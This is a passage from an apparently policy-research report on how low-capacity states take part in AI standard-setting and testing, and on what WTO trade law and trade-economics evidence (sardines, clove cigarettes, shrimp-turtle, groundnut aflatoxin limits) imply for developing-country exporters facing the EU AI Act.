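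The World Internet Conference gives its top two grades for standard-setting only to participating members of SC 42, who have a full vote. About two-thirds of its 24 countries received one of these grades, so at least that share can vote. This figure doesn't cover observers, and the share with a vote is probably much lower among the low-capacity states that the sample leaves out. The grades are also a poor measure of influence. A country needs a national AI standard to earn one, but an unaltered copy of an international standard counts. A country could therefore qualify with a text that its own experts did not help write, as long as it also votes and has, for example, a plan for future standards.

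### What governments said in Geneva

Every government could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN promised each country "a seat at the table" on its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, most of the world's governments came. But the Dialogue is for discussion and does not write standards. It meets again in New York in May 2027.

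Orembo paraphrases several delegates who spoke in the session on safety, and may simplify what they meant. A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks. Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Thematic discussion 3*, and the UN does not treat it as an official record.

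Pakistan's IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told the plenary that the benefits of AI can be universal only if countries close a widening gap in capability. Khawaja asked for shared computing resources, open-source models and investment in skills (Ministry of IT & Telecommunication, 2026). At the UN General Assembly in September, Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that pacing must not become a form of "gatekeeping", according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Pakistan apparently accepts the case for safety limits but objects to a few countries setting them alone.

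Unlike most developing countries, Costa Rica belongs to the OECD and helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention. But its minister's complaint was about evidence, and a vote does not solve that problem. A delegation from a country with few testers still has to base its arguments on other people's findings.

Others at the Dialogue described the same shortage. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that digital divides had left most developing countries without the capabilities to build and govern AI. Song Haitao, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI and heads a Shanghai research institute, pointed to gaps in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting across the Global South, according to Wang and Chen's report for China's state news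 agency, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). Song also praised China's training programmes for developing countries, so the remarks also promoted China as a source of help. The co-chairs' summary, which appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists computing power, skills and institutional capacity among the divides that shape which countries can govern AI.

The developing countries did not all want the same rules. Uruguay delivered the joint statement of the Group of 77 (2026) and China, which represents most of them. EJIL: Talk! notes that the joint statement does not mention human rights, whereas Uruguay's own statement called for AI to be based on human rights law, as did those of the EU and Australia. Access to the technology came up repeatedly.

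### Barred, unable or not interested

Low-capacity states are excluded from testing mostly for practical reasons. The AI Act doesn't stop a Pakistani university from downloading an open-weight model and testing it in Urdu. The main things the university would lack are staff, money and a client who wants the result. To test closed models, even researchers in rich countries need the developer's permission.

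Both kinds of exclusion occur in writing the rules. Ghana had no vote on the Council of Europe's text and has none on European standards, and training more experts would not change that. Low-capacity states can take part in SC 42 and at the UN, but they lack the capacity to contribute much. The evidence for this lack of capacity is weaker than it looks because it consists of interviews, speeches and lists of institutions. A better measure would be the number of experts each country sends to SC 42 and the number of its comments that change a draft. Neither Dias nor the World Internet Conference provides these figures.

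Some governments also stay away because they have other priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from thirteen countries. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development. The paper rates attention to safety as low in six of the thirteen strategies (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) and high only in those of Morocco and Nigeria. Where the documents discussed safety, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs, with little on the dangers of the most advanced models. The ratings depend on the researchers' own reading, and official documents are better evidence of how a government presents its priorities than of what it does.

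A government short of doctors and electricity can reasonably give AI safety a low priority. Iluobe and Selvan only partly agree, because AI-generated disinformation and misuse of surveillance already affect African countries. They also suspect that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

Fear of retaliation may keep some governments from requiring tests. Dias points out that the EU's AI Act has provoked tariff threats, and that most developing countries, especially those that depend on foreign aid, could not withstand similar pressure. The brief gives no example of a developing country that has dropped a testing rule for this reason.

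## What does trade law say when a standard keeps poorer countries out?

A government that objects to another country's product rules can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its case will usually rest on the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), which came into force in 1995 and covers standards, technical regulations and conformity assessment. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the agreement aims to prevent unnecessary obstacles to trade while leaving governments enough discretion to protect health, security, consumers and the environment. The preamble also recognises that developing countries may have special difficulties with standards and testing, but most of the agreement's duties towards those countries have looser wording than its other duties.

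### Firm duties and loose ones

Article 2 covers technical regulations. A government may not treat an imported product less favourably than a like product from home or from any other country. Under Article 2.2, its rules also may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, or the protection of health, safety or the environment. Other aims can also qualify. Whether a rule is necessary depends partly on what could happen if it did not achieve its aim, so a government can be stricter with heart monitors than with headphones.

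Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows an international standard and serves one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise. The Agreement defines an international standards body as one that every WTO member's national body can join. ISO and IEC should meet this definition, but CEN and CENELEC are regional bodies.

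Under Article 5, foreign suppliers must have access to conformity assessment on conditions no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers "in a comparable situation". The procedure may not be stricter than the importing country needs for "adequate confidence" that products conform. Fees must be equitable, and officials must protect confidential information. If a manufacturer changes a product after approval, the new assessment may cover only what is necessary to restore confidence.

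Article 6, on foreign test results, matters most to a country without trusted laboratories. Importing governments must accept such results "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to their own. They can treat a laboratory's accreditation as a sign of competence, and they can limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country has designated. The importing government decides whom to trust, but it must consider the matter in good faith.

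| Article | Subject | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Equal treatment of like products | Binding |
| 2.2 | No more restriction than a legitimate objective needs | Binding |
| 2.4 | International standards as the basis of technical regulations | Binding, unless the standard would not serve the purpose |
| 2.12 | A reasonable interval before a rule takes effect | Binding, except in emergencies |
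| 5.1 | Equal access to conformity assessment, and no needless strictness | Binding |
| 6.1 | Acceptance of foreign test results | "Whenever possible", and only if the importer is satisfied |
| 6.3 and 6.4 | Mutual recognition agreements, and a role for foreign certifiers | Encouragement only |
| 11 | Advice and technical assistance on request | Binding, but mostly on terms that both sides must agree |
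| 12.3 | Developing countries' needs in the drafting of rules | Governments must "take account" of them |
| 12.4 | Developing countries' use of international standards | They need not follow standards that do not suit their needs |
| 12.8 | Temporary exemptions for developing countries | The TBT Committee may grant them on request |

Articles 12.4 and 12.8 concern the rules a developing country makes for itself. They may help a ministry in Dhaka that cannot yet meet all its duties under the agreement, but they do not help a Bangladeshi firm that wants to sell in Europe. The relevant provision for that firm is Article 12.3, which is meant to keep rich countries' requirements from creating unnecessary obstacles to developing countries' exports.

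### Peru and the sardines

Peru won a case in 2002 with the help of an international standard. European Community law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around the coasts of Europe. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*, and could not sell it in Europe under any name containing that word. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, had a standard that kept the plain word "sardines" for the European species but let sellers call other species "X sardines", where X was a country, a region or the species. Peru argued that Article 2.4 obliged the Community to use this standard.

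The panel, which hears a WTO dispute first, agreed, and so did the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. They disagreed about the burden of proof. The panel had required the Europeans to show that the Codex standard was unsuitable, whereas the Appellate Body held that Peru had to show that the standard was effective and appropriate for European aims. Peru could do this because there was evidence that consumers in most of Europe did not associate the word "sardines" with only one species, so a label such as "Pacific sardines" would not mislead them. The Europeans changed their law in 2003.

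Peru's exporters could already meet the international standard, which required only a different label. A country whose firms cannot pass a test gains much less from Article 2.4, because the international standard may contain the same test.

### Indonesia and the clove cigarettes

In June 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and cherry to discourage young people from smoking, but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes, nearly all American-made, had about a quarter of the US market. Clove cigarettes had about 0.1 per cent and came mostly from Indonesia. Indonesia brought a complaint under many articles of the TBT Agreement.

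Indonesia won its discrimination claim against the U.S. ban on clove cigarettes. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. – Clove Cigarettes Panel Report* (2011) quotes the panel's reasoning that the ban removed imported clove cigarettes from the market but left domestic menthol cigarettes, a like product, on sale. The United States argued that banning menthol cigarettes might burden the health care system and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes.

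Indonesia also won two procedural points. The United States had not notified other WTO members of the draft law, and it had let the ban take effect after three months. WTO ministers had agreed in 2001 that a "reasonable interval" under Article 2.12 normally means at least six months. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises the US Congress, once the complainant shows that the interval was shorter than six months, the other side has to show that it was reasonable.

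Indonesia's claims under Articles 2.2 and 12.3 were among those that failed, according to Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia. The WTO panel's report, *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2011), examines Indonesia's argument that the ban was unnecessary because it made no material contribution to reducing youth smoking. The panel considered whether clove cigarettes were more harmful than others, whether young people smoked them in more than insignificant numbers, whether it mattered that other popular flavoured tobacco products stayed legal, and whether research showed that a ban would deter young smokers. It found that Indonesia had not proved its case on any of these points, nor shown that a less restrictive measure would protect young people equally well.

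To win under Article 12.3, Indonesia had to show that it was a developing country, that the ban affected its special development, financial and trade needs, and that the United States had failed to take account of them. The panel held that Indonesia had not proved a breach. It is difficult for an outsider to prove that a foreign legislature did not consider something. Even a successful claim might not have changed the ban, because a government may consider a developing country's needs and still decide against it. A panel had read similar words in the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health this way in a 2006 case about genetically modified crops.

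A government that loses a trade dispute over discrimination can comply by removing the difference in treatment, without necessarily admitting the import. In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia wins tobacco dispute with US* (2012), trade ministry official Iman Pambagyo calls the victory important for other countries as well. The Congressional Research Service was already reporting that the United States would probably keep its ban on clove cigarettes, and the ban was still in place when the two governments settled in 2014.

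### What a complaint can achieve today

The complainant has to make the initial case on almost every point, which takes lawyers, trade data and often scientific evidence. Peru had help from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, a Geneva organisation that gives poorer members cheap legal services. Only governments can bring a dispute, so our Nairobi company would first have to persuade Kenya's trade ministry that its contract was worth a complaint. By 2024 Bangladesh was the only least developed country that had ever brought one, against India over batteries.

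The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when it lost its quorum because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members. Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal. Poorer countries have used this tactic too. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after the EU won a case against Indonesian restrictions on nickel ore exports.

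The EU and a group of other WTO members, including Pakistan and Peru, have agreed to use arbitration in place of the appeals that are no longer available. So a complaint against the AI Act from one of those countries could still produce a binding result. A complainant outside the group has less reason to bring a case, although it can offer to join the group.

### Is an AI system a product?

The TBT Agreement covers goods and expressly excludes services. A diagnostic device that contains AI is clearly a good, but a chatbot or credit-scoring tool that runs on a remote server looks more like a service.

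*EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (Ko, 2026), a Korean-language article by a South Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, divides the EU AI Act's rules in two. The rules on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices probably fall under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). It is uncertain whether the agreement also covers the rules on systems that customers use over the internet. In a 1997 case about magazines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that one measure can come under both the agreement on goods and the agreement on services. On this reading, the TBT Agreement might apply to a device but not to the online service that comes with it. Ko worries that governments would then not have to announce all of a new rule to their trading partners.

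For the Nairobi company, the difference between goods and services could be large. If it sells cameras with built-in face recognition, the necessity test and the limits on conformity assessment apply. If it scores loan applicants from a server in Kenya, it would probably have to rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which requires a country to treat foreign suppliers the same as its own only in the sectors it has listed. GATS rules on technical requirements are also much less detailed.

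A second difficulty is that the Act regulates how firms work as well as what they sell. A technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, set out its characteristics or the related production methods, and be compulsory. Duties to manage risk and keep records mostly govern a company's conduct. In a 2014 case on seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics. More recently, a panel in a palm oil dispute between Malaysia and the EU accepted that a fuel's eligibility to count as renewable energy was one of its characteristics, which may make it easier to treat "high-risk" as a characteristic of software.

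Ko concludes that the Act is a technical regulation and notes that the EU notified it to the WTO as one. But the TBT Committee, where all members meet, encourages governments to notify measures even when they are unsure of the effect on trade, so a notification isn't an admission. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, Azevedo (2024) considers it an open question whether AI fits the TBT framework, but sees the WTO as a promising place for AI rules because it has binding obligations and a way to enforce them. Most other AI initiatives consist of voluntary principles or have few participants. The enforcement argument is weaker now that a losing government can block a ruling.

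### Would the EU AI Act pass?

No WTO panel has ruled on the Act, so the answers come from legal scholars. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the practices that the Act bans outright, such as using software to infer employees' emotions at work and building databases of faces by indiscriminately scraping the internet. It finds that the bans could conflict with both agreements. A ban is the most restrictive measure a government can take, and a complainant could argue that safeguards would be enough. The EU would reply that no safeguard protects people's rights equally well. Bans are a minor problem for low-capacity states, whose firms are more likely to struggle with the requirements for lawful systems.

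Ko analyses those requirements and finds several points of friction with Article 5:

- If the authorities demanded a new assessment after minor updates, the procedure would be stricter than adequate confidence requires. If they were too lenient, it would give no confidence at all.
- Training data must be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Nobody can check this fully for very large datasets, so a strict reading could demand the impossible.
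- A notified body can, where necessary, examine the trained model and its parameters. Companies usually protect these as trade secrets, and such access may not even reveal why a model made a particular decision.
- The EU could reject an international standard as too weak on fundamental rights and impose its own specifications instead, which might breach the duty to use international guidance.

Ko describes these as tensions and does not claim that a panel would find a breach. Ko attributes them mainly to a treaty written for physical products that stay the same after testing.

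The EU has good answers to most of the objections. It reserves outside assessment for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, where mistakes can do serious harm, so it would be hard to argue that it has ignored less burdensome procedures. European firms go through the same procedures as foreign ones. Foreign providers have to pay for a representative in the EU, but the authorities need somebody within reach who can answer for the product. The Act easily meets the six-month minimum, since the EU published it in July 2024 and the rules for Annex III uses apply from December 2027. The European standards are late, but Article 2.12 counts the six months from the publication of the regulation, not of the standards that support it.

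The EU's choice of standards is probably the most open to challenge. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when CEN and CENELEC wrote their own management standard, EN 18286. The TBT Agreement's code of practice requires standards bodies to start from international standards, a duty much like the one Peru relied on in the sardines case. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage its own risks, while the Act is meant to protect the people an AI system affects. Under the sardines ruling, the complainant would then have to prove that the international standard serves that aim well enough. This would be much harder to prove than Peru's case, which needed evidence of what shoppers understood by a word.

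### Who has objected so far

Members most often discuss each other's rules in the TBT Committee. A government must usually notify other members of a draft technical regulation that could significantly affect trade if the draft departs from international standards or if no such standard exists. Other members can then comment in writing, and the government must take their comments into account. A member that is still dissatisfied can raise a "specific trade concern" at a meeting. By November 2024 members had raised 846 of these concerns and fought 11 disputes. By June 2025 they had notified more than 500 measures on digital products, including AI, and about 50 of these measures led to concerns.

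The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern about it in March 2022. China considered the definition of an AI system too broad and objected to giving supervisors access to source code. The EU replied that the definition was technology-neutral and drew on the OECD's, and that authorities could ask for source code only if they gave reasons and needed it to assess a high-risk system. In later meetings China also criticised the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines.

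One of China's objections was that requiring data to be "free of errors and complete" was unrealistic for machine learning. EU lawmakers later added "to the best extent possible". China's objection may not have prompted the change, because companies in Europe had criticised the same phrase.

China counts as a developing country at the WTO, but it is one of the two leading AI powers and has plenty of testers. Ko mentions no objection to the Act from any other country. A low-capacity state had the same right to comment as China and did not need a vote in CEN or CENELEC to use it. But someone in its government would have had to read the notification, work out what the draft law meant for local firms, and write to the EU in time. The WTO's secretariat must alert developing countries to notifications about products of particular interest to them, but this does little for a country that does not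 yet export the product. The Committee is also less open than it appears, because members settle many concerns privately and publish nothing about the outcome.

### Refusing AI from uncertified states

Some proposals for AI governance go much further than the Act. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest that an International AI Organization should certify whole states, and that its members should refuse goods from uncertified states if those goods incorporate AI. They argue that such restrictions would be lawful, assuming that trade law applies to AI.

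Their first reason is that the WTO's general agreements on goods and services let governments take measures necessary to protect life and health, provided that these do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably or serve as disguised protectionism. The second is that both agreements have exceptions for essential security interests. The third is that the TBT Agreement accepts national security and safety as legitimate objectives and favours international standards, which the new organisation could supply.

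A panel would weigh how important the interest is, how much the measure helps protect it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think preventing serious harm from AI is obviously important. They acknowledge that the measure's contribution and the alternatives would depend on its design, but think that controls in line with agreed standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks.

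Their argument pays too little attention to discrimination against individual exporters. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled on a US law that banned shrimp from countries without a US certificate that their fleets protected sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand had complained. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but it found that the United States had applied the law unjustifiably, partly because it refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the approved equipment. The United States had also given some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and more help with the technology, while the four complainants had only four months. The Appellate Body upheld the system in 2001, after the United States had made it more flexible and tried to negotiate.

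A ban on all AI from an uncertified state would have the same weakness if a careful developer there had no way to prove its own product was safe. The shrimp ruling is probably the best precedent for low-capacity states, since it obliges a country that certifies others to consider their different conditions. But it requires only flexibility and a fair chance at certification, and does not guarantee a certificate.

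### If Kenya complained

Suppose Kenya challenged the rule that only a notified body can approve the Nairobi company's face-recognition cameras while the biometric standards are incomplete. Kenya would argue that it has no such body and that the company cannot afford a European one.

The EU could argue that it treats suppliers equally because a Portuguese competitor needs the same certificate from the same bodies. Kenya's lack of capacity might even count against it. Ko explains that in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over railway equipment, the Appellate Body held that whether two suppliers are in a "comparable situation" depends partly on whether the regulator can verify that their products conform. If European officials can supervise a certifier in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi, a panel could accept that they may treat the two differently.

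To show that the EU's procedure is stricter than necessary, Kenya would have to name a less restrictive one that gives the EU the same confidence. It could propose that the EU accept reports from a Kenyan laboratory, but without an established system for accrediting AI testers it would struggle to show that the reports were equally reliable. Kenya would face the same problem under Article 6. Under Article 12.3 it would have to prove that the EU had not considered its needs. The EU could respond by citing the postponed deadlines and the simpler paperwork for small firms, even though it introduced both largely to help its own companies.

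Trade law forbids discrimination and needless restriction, so a necessary test that applies equally to everyone is lawful even if no firm from a poor country can pass it. Kenya would have a better chance with a narrower complaint, for example that a notified body charged foreign clients unfair fees, kept them waiting longer than European ones, or repeated a whole assessment after a small update. Winning such a complaint would make the certificate cheaper or quicker to get.

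The TBT Agreement does not cover some obstacles. It binds governments, so it does not apply when a bank requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a private contract. It also excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so it probably offers no remedy against South Korea's preference for certified AI in public contracts. A separate WTO agreement covers government purchasing, but it binds only the members that have signed it, and few developing countries have.

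Kenya would be in a stronger position as an importer. It could require chatbots to pass a safety test in Kiswahili even if the international standard used only English, arguing that an English test would not achieve its purpose. It would have to apply the test to Kenyan and foreign systems alike, notify other WTO members of the draft, allow time for comments and normally wait six months before enforcing it. The TBT Agreement also permits reasonable spot checks on products already on the market.

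## What have foreign product standards done to developing countries' exports?

A government may lawfully require a test that is necessary but that few exporters in poorer countries can pass. Economists have tried to measure how much trade those countries lose to such requirements. Most of the evidence concerns food, which makes up a large part of many poor countries' exports. Food rules are also easier to study than most, because limits on pesticides and toxins are numbers that researchers can compare across countries.

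### Why a test weighs more on a small exporter

A laboratory charges about the same to test a solar lantern whether the manufacturer sells 1,000 or 100,000 of them. Testing is therefore largely a fixed cost, which a big firm can spread over more units. Better materials are a variable cost, which the firm pays for every unit.

Suppose a company wants to sell lanterns in a country that admits only certified ones. In this example, which uses invented figures, testing and a certificate valid for two years cost $8,000, and the company earns $4 on each lantern before that expense. It has to sell 2,000 lanterns in two years to break even. If there is no accredited laboratory nearby, it also has to spend $6,000 to ship samples abroad and hire a consultant who knows the foreign procedure, which raises the break-even point to 3,500 lanterns. A company that expects to sell 3,000 would make $4,000 with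 a local laboratory and lose $2,000 without one. For a company that sells 100,000, the extra cost is six cents a lantern.

Foreign rules can also change the profit on each lantern:

| Invented case | Profit per lantern | Break-even sales, local laboratory | Break-even sales, no local laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification changes nothing else | $4 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| The rules require a better battery | $3 | 2,667 | 4,667 |
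| Buyers pay more for a certified lantern | $5 | 1,600 | 2,800 |

A standard can thus reduce exports by raising costs or increase them by reassuring buyers. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of its World Development Report 2025, describes how these costs differ between countries. Germany has more than 12,000 auditors for ISO 9001, the international quality management standard, while Ethiopia has fewer than 100. The certifier's fee may be no higher in a poor country, but the associated consultants, equipment and transport take up a larger share of a firm's costs. Exporters may also need several certificates for the same goods. A Pakistani textile manufacturer reports spending about $5,000 a year on each of 15 sustainability standards and labels that its buyers require, many of which overlap.

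*The cost of compliance with product standards for firms in developing countries* (Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson, 2005) gives the best-known estimate of the total. It used a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries that had to meet the requirements of major importing countries. The fixed cost of compliance averaged about $425,000 per firm, or 4.7 per cent of the value the firm added to its inputs. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's compliance investment raised its variable production costs by 0.06 to 0.13 per cent.

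The $425,000 covers much more than laboratory fees, since firms may have to redesign products and buy equipment. It is also an average for fairly large companies. If the two averages can be combined, the typical firm added about $9 million in value a year, so the figure is a poor guide to costs at a workshop with 20 employees. Costs also vary widely between industries. For shrimp exporters in Nicaragua, the initial cost of meeting quality and safety standards was less than 3 per cent of a year's exports, and upkeep cost less than 1 per cent.

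### The groundnut forecast and what happened next

Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce in groundnuts, maize and other crops, and they can cause liver cancer. Before 2002 each European country set its own limit. African groundnut exporters faced limits ranging from 1 to 25 parts per billion for aflatoxin B1, the most dangerous type. The EU then adopted a common limit of 2 parts per billion for edible groundnuts, compared with roughly 10 under the international Codex standard.

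Shortly before the change, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *A race to the top*, predicted that it would cut African exports of nuts, cereals and dried fruit to Europe by 64 per cent, or $670 million, compared with the international standard, while preventing about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, and added each importer's aflatoxin limit. The data covered 15 European and nine African countries from 1989 to 1998. A companion study, Otsuki and Wilson (2001), in *What price precaution*, estimated that a 10 per cent tighter limit would reduce imports of edible groundnuts by 11 per cent.

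The $670 million was a forecast, though people often quote it as a loss that Africa suffered. Xiong and Beghin (2010), in *Aflatoxin Redux*, checked the groundnut part of it against trade up to 2006, four years after the new limit took effect. They point out that the original study had only one limit for each European country and had to assume that it applied throughout the decade. If a country with a strict limit bought few African groundnuts for an unrelated reason, such as long-standing suppliers elsewhere, the model would wrongly attribute the low imports to the limit.

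Xiong and Beghin first ran much the same analysis and again found that a 10 per cent stricter limit went with nearly 10 per cent less trade in edible groundnuts and groundnut oil. The effect disappeared when they gave each importing country its own baseline, so that the estimate relied only on changes in each country's limit. It was also absent from a model that included cases of no trade, which the original analysis had left out and which made up 88 per cent of the observations for edible groundnuts. Each African country's supply of groundnuts for export did consistently predict how much it sold.

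Xiong and Beghin offer two explanations and favour the first. Poor harvests, roads and storage may have held exports back so much that the limit made no further difference, or European shoppers may have bought more nuts because they trusted them, which would offset the exporters' costs. The first explanation fits reports that some African shipments had far exceeded even the international limit, so they would have failed with or without the stricter European one.

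This does not prove that the limit was harmless. One of Xiong and Beghin's statistical methods still linked a 10 per cent tighter limit to a drop of about a fifth in groundnut oil exports. But the same method linked a tighter limit to more trade in edible groundnuts, and they find its results too extreme to be plausible. They also did not test the forecasts for cereals and dried fruit. Still, the later figures do not show the drastic fall in groundnut exports that the forecast implied.

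### Small firms and pesticide limits

Unlike national totals, data on individual firms can show which firms stop exporting. Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson (2015), in *Product Standards and Firms’ Export Decisions*, combined customs records of every exporter in 42 developing countries with the pesticide limits that 63 importing countries set for 243 farm products between 2006 and 2012. For each product, they measured how much stricter the importing country's limits were than the exporting country's. They compared the same firm, selling the same product to the same country, before and after the limits changed. This avoids the main problem with the groundnut forecast, because a permanent feature of a firm or country cannot explain a change over time.

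When an importing country's product standards became stricter relative to those in the exporter's own country, firms were less likely to sell there, and those that did sold less. Fewer new exporters entered the market, and small firms were deterred more than large ones. Exporters were also more likely to leave, after controlling for firm size.

Part of the obstacle seems to be a lack of information. Large firms had no clear advantage over small ones when they introduced a new product in a country where they already sold other farm goods, presumably because even the small firms had learned how the rules worked there. The effect on new entrants was also somewhat weaker if other firms from their country already sold the same product in that market, although the statistical evidence for this is thin. Fernandes and colleagues advise governments to help exporters by providing testing facilities.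 The study's estimates are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size, because its method for predicting a firm's decisions can produce probabilities below zero or above one.

A more recent study, *Pesticide Regulatory Heterogeneity, Foreign Sourcing, and Global Agricultural Value Chains* by Fiankor, Dalheimer and Mack, gives clearer magnitudes, but for importers rather than exporters. It covers about 10,000 Swiss importers from 2016 to 2018. When Swiss pesticide limits were stricter than the supplying country's by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, imports fell by 18 per cent on average, about as much as a 24 per cent tariff would have reduced them. Imports fell by 24 per cent for firms with fewer than ten employees and by 12 per cent for large firms.

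Swiss importers mostly kept the same range of products but bought less of each, at higher prices. Fiankor and colleagues conclude that the rules raised variable costs more than fixed ones. The gap between small and large importers may therefore be due more to small firms' lack of specialised staff than to fees. Two-thirds of the firms imported in only one branch of the food trade, and they lost more than firms with a wider range. The importers bought from both rich and poor countries, so the 24 per cent does not measure what small growers in Africa lost.

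Goods that cannot meet a country's strict standards often go to other markets. The World Bank finds that poorer countries' exports tend to move to less demanding markets, while rich countries buy more from one another. Burundi sends most of its rubber to Peru, whereas Mexico sells its rubber mainly to China, the United States and the EU, where rules are stricter.

### When exporters upgraded

Some economists think the research on lost trade gives too gloomy a picture. In *Standards and agro-food exports from developing countries*, Jaffee and Henson try to rebalance a debate in which, they say, the usual complaint is that poorer countries lack the technical and administrative capacity to comply, or that importers use standards to protect their own producers. In *Understanding Developing Country Strategic Responses to the Enhancement of Food Safety Standards*, Henson and Jaffee (2008) review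 the evidence and case studies of particular countries and products. They conclude that food safety standards can be a barrier but can also help exporters compete. They are wary of generalizing because the effect depends on the product, the country, the standard and even the firm.

*Trade, Standards, and Poverty* (Maertens and Swinnen, 2009) found that Senegal's vegetable exports to the EU grew sharply even as European food standards tightened. Exporters adapted by growing more of the vegetables on their own large estates, and the small farmers who had supplied them under contract lost much of that role. Poor households still gained, the poorest more than before, but mainly through wages earned on the estates.

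The benefits don't always spread beyond certified producers. According to the World Bank, wages in Costa Rica rose in certified sectors and fell in others. In Chile, stricter technical regulations raised average quality mainly because better firms took sales from worse ones.

Research on the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards, which includes ISO 9001, is more encouraging. A 2008 study by Clougherty and Grajek, cited in *Agreements on product standards in a three-country model of international oligopoly* (Yanase, Kurata and Lin, 2024), found that the spread of these standards in developing countries attracted foreign investment and increased exports. A certificate may help a firm more if its country has a poor reputation for quality, because foreign buyers have fewer other reasons to trust the firm. In Tunisia, foreign companies brought ISO 9001 and environmental standards to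 the car parts industry, which has grown by about 10 per cent a year since 2010 and employs 90,000 people.

The World Bank also reviewed 28 studies of firms that adopted various kinds of standards. All 12 results on sales growth were positive, as were 13 of 16 on profits and four of six on exports. Part of the reason is that better-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate. The successes also do not include firms that could not afford a certificate or went out of business trying to get one.

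Mangelsdorf, Portugal-Perez and Wilson, in *Food standards and exports*, found a similar benefit for a whole country. They followed seven Chinese food products from 1992 to 2008 and found that China's own standards, both voluntary and compulsory, raised its exports. But China chose these standards itself and had a large state bureaucracy to support them, unlike a low-capacity state that has to meet somebody else's requirements.

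*Standards and Export Decisions* helps to reconcile the two sides of the debate by separating the effect of meeting a standard from the effect of having to prove it. It uses the same World Bank survey as the $425,000 estimate. Firms that met foreign quality standards exported more, to more countries and in a wider range of products. Firms that faced certification procedures sold fewer products in fewer countries. Fernandes and colleagues criticise the research for relying on firms' own opinions about whether standards had affected them, and a correlation cannot show that the procedures caused the difference. If the paper is right, though, a country can benefit from better production methods and still lose trade because proving that its firms use them is expensive.

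### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covers software. Compliance with the EU's AI Act is largely a fixed cost, as in the lantern example, so it would be a greater burden on our 30-employee Nairobi company than on a large European competitor. But software costs very little to copy, so the company keeps more of the price of each extra sale, and a few contracts might cover the cost. If the product changes often, though, the company might have only a few months to earn back the cost of one assessment before it needs the next.

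Distance from a laboratory matters less for AI than for lanterns or groundnuts. A tester in Lisbon can run a Kenyan company's model over the internet, without shipping samples or waiting for customs. An audit of how the company is managed, such as the one for ISO/IEC 42001, is harder to do from abroad. Meeting the official rules may also not be enough, as in the food trade, where the World Bank notes that private standards determine whether a product reaches the shelf.

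Many low-capacity states export little AI, so they currently have few sales to lose. The groundnut research suggests that cheaper certificates alone would not change this. A country whose AI firms lack computing power, training data and customers has a supply problem, like a groundnut exporter with poor harvests. Some firms may never have tried to export because they expected the paperwork to be too expensive, and they would not appear in trade figures.

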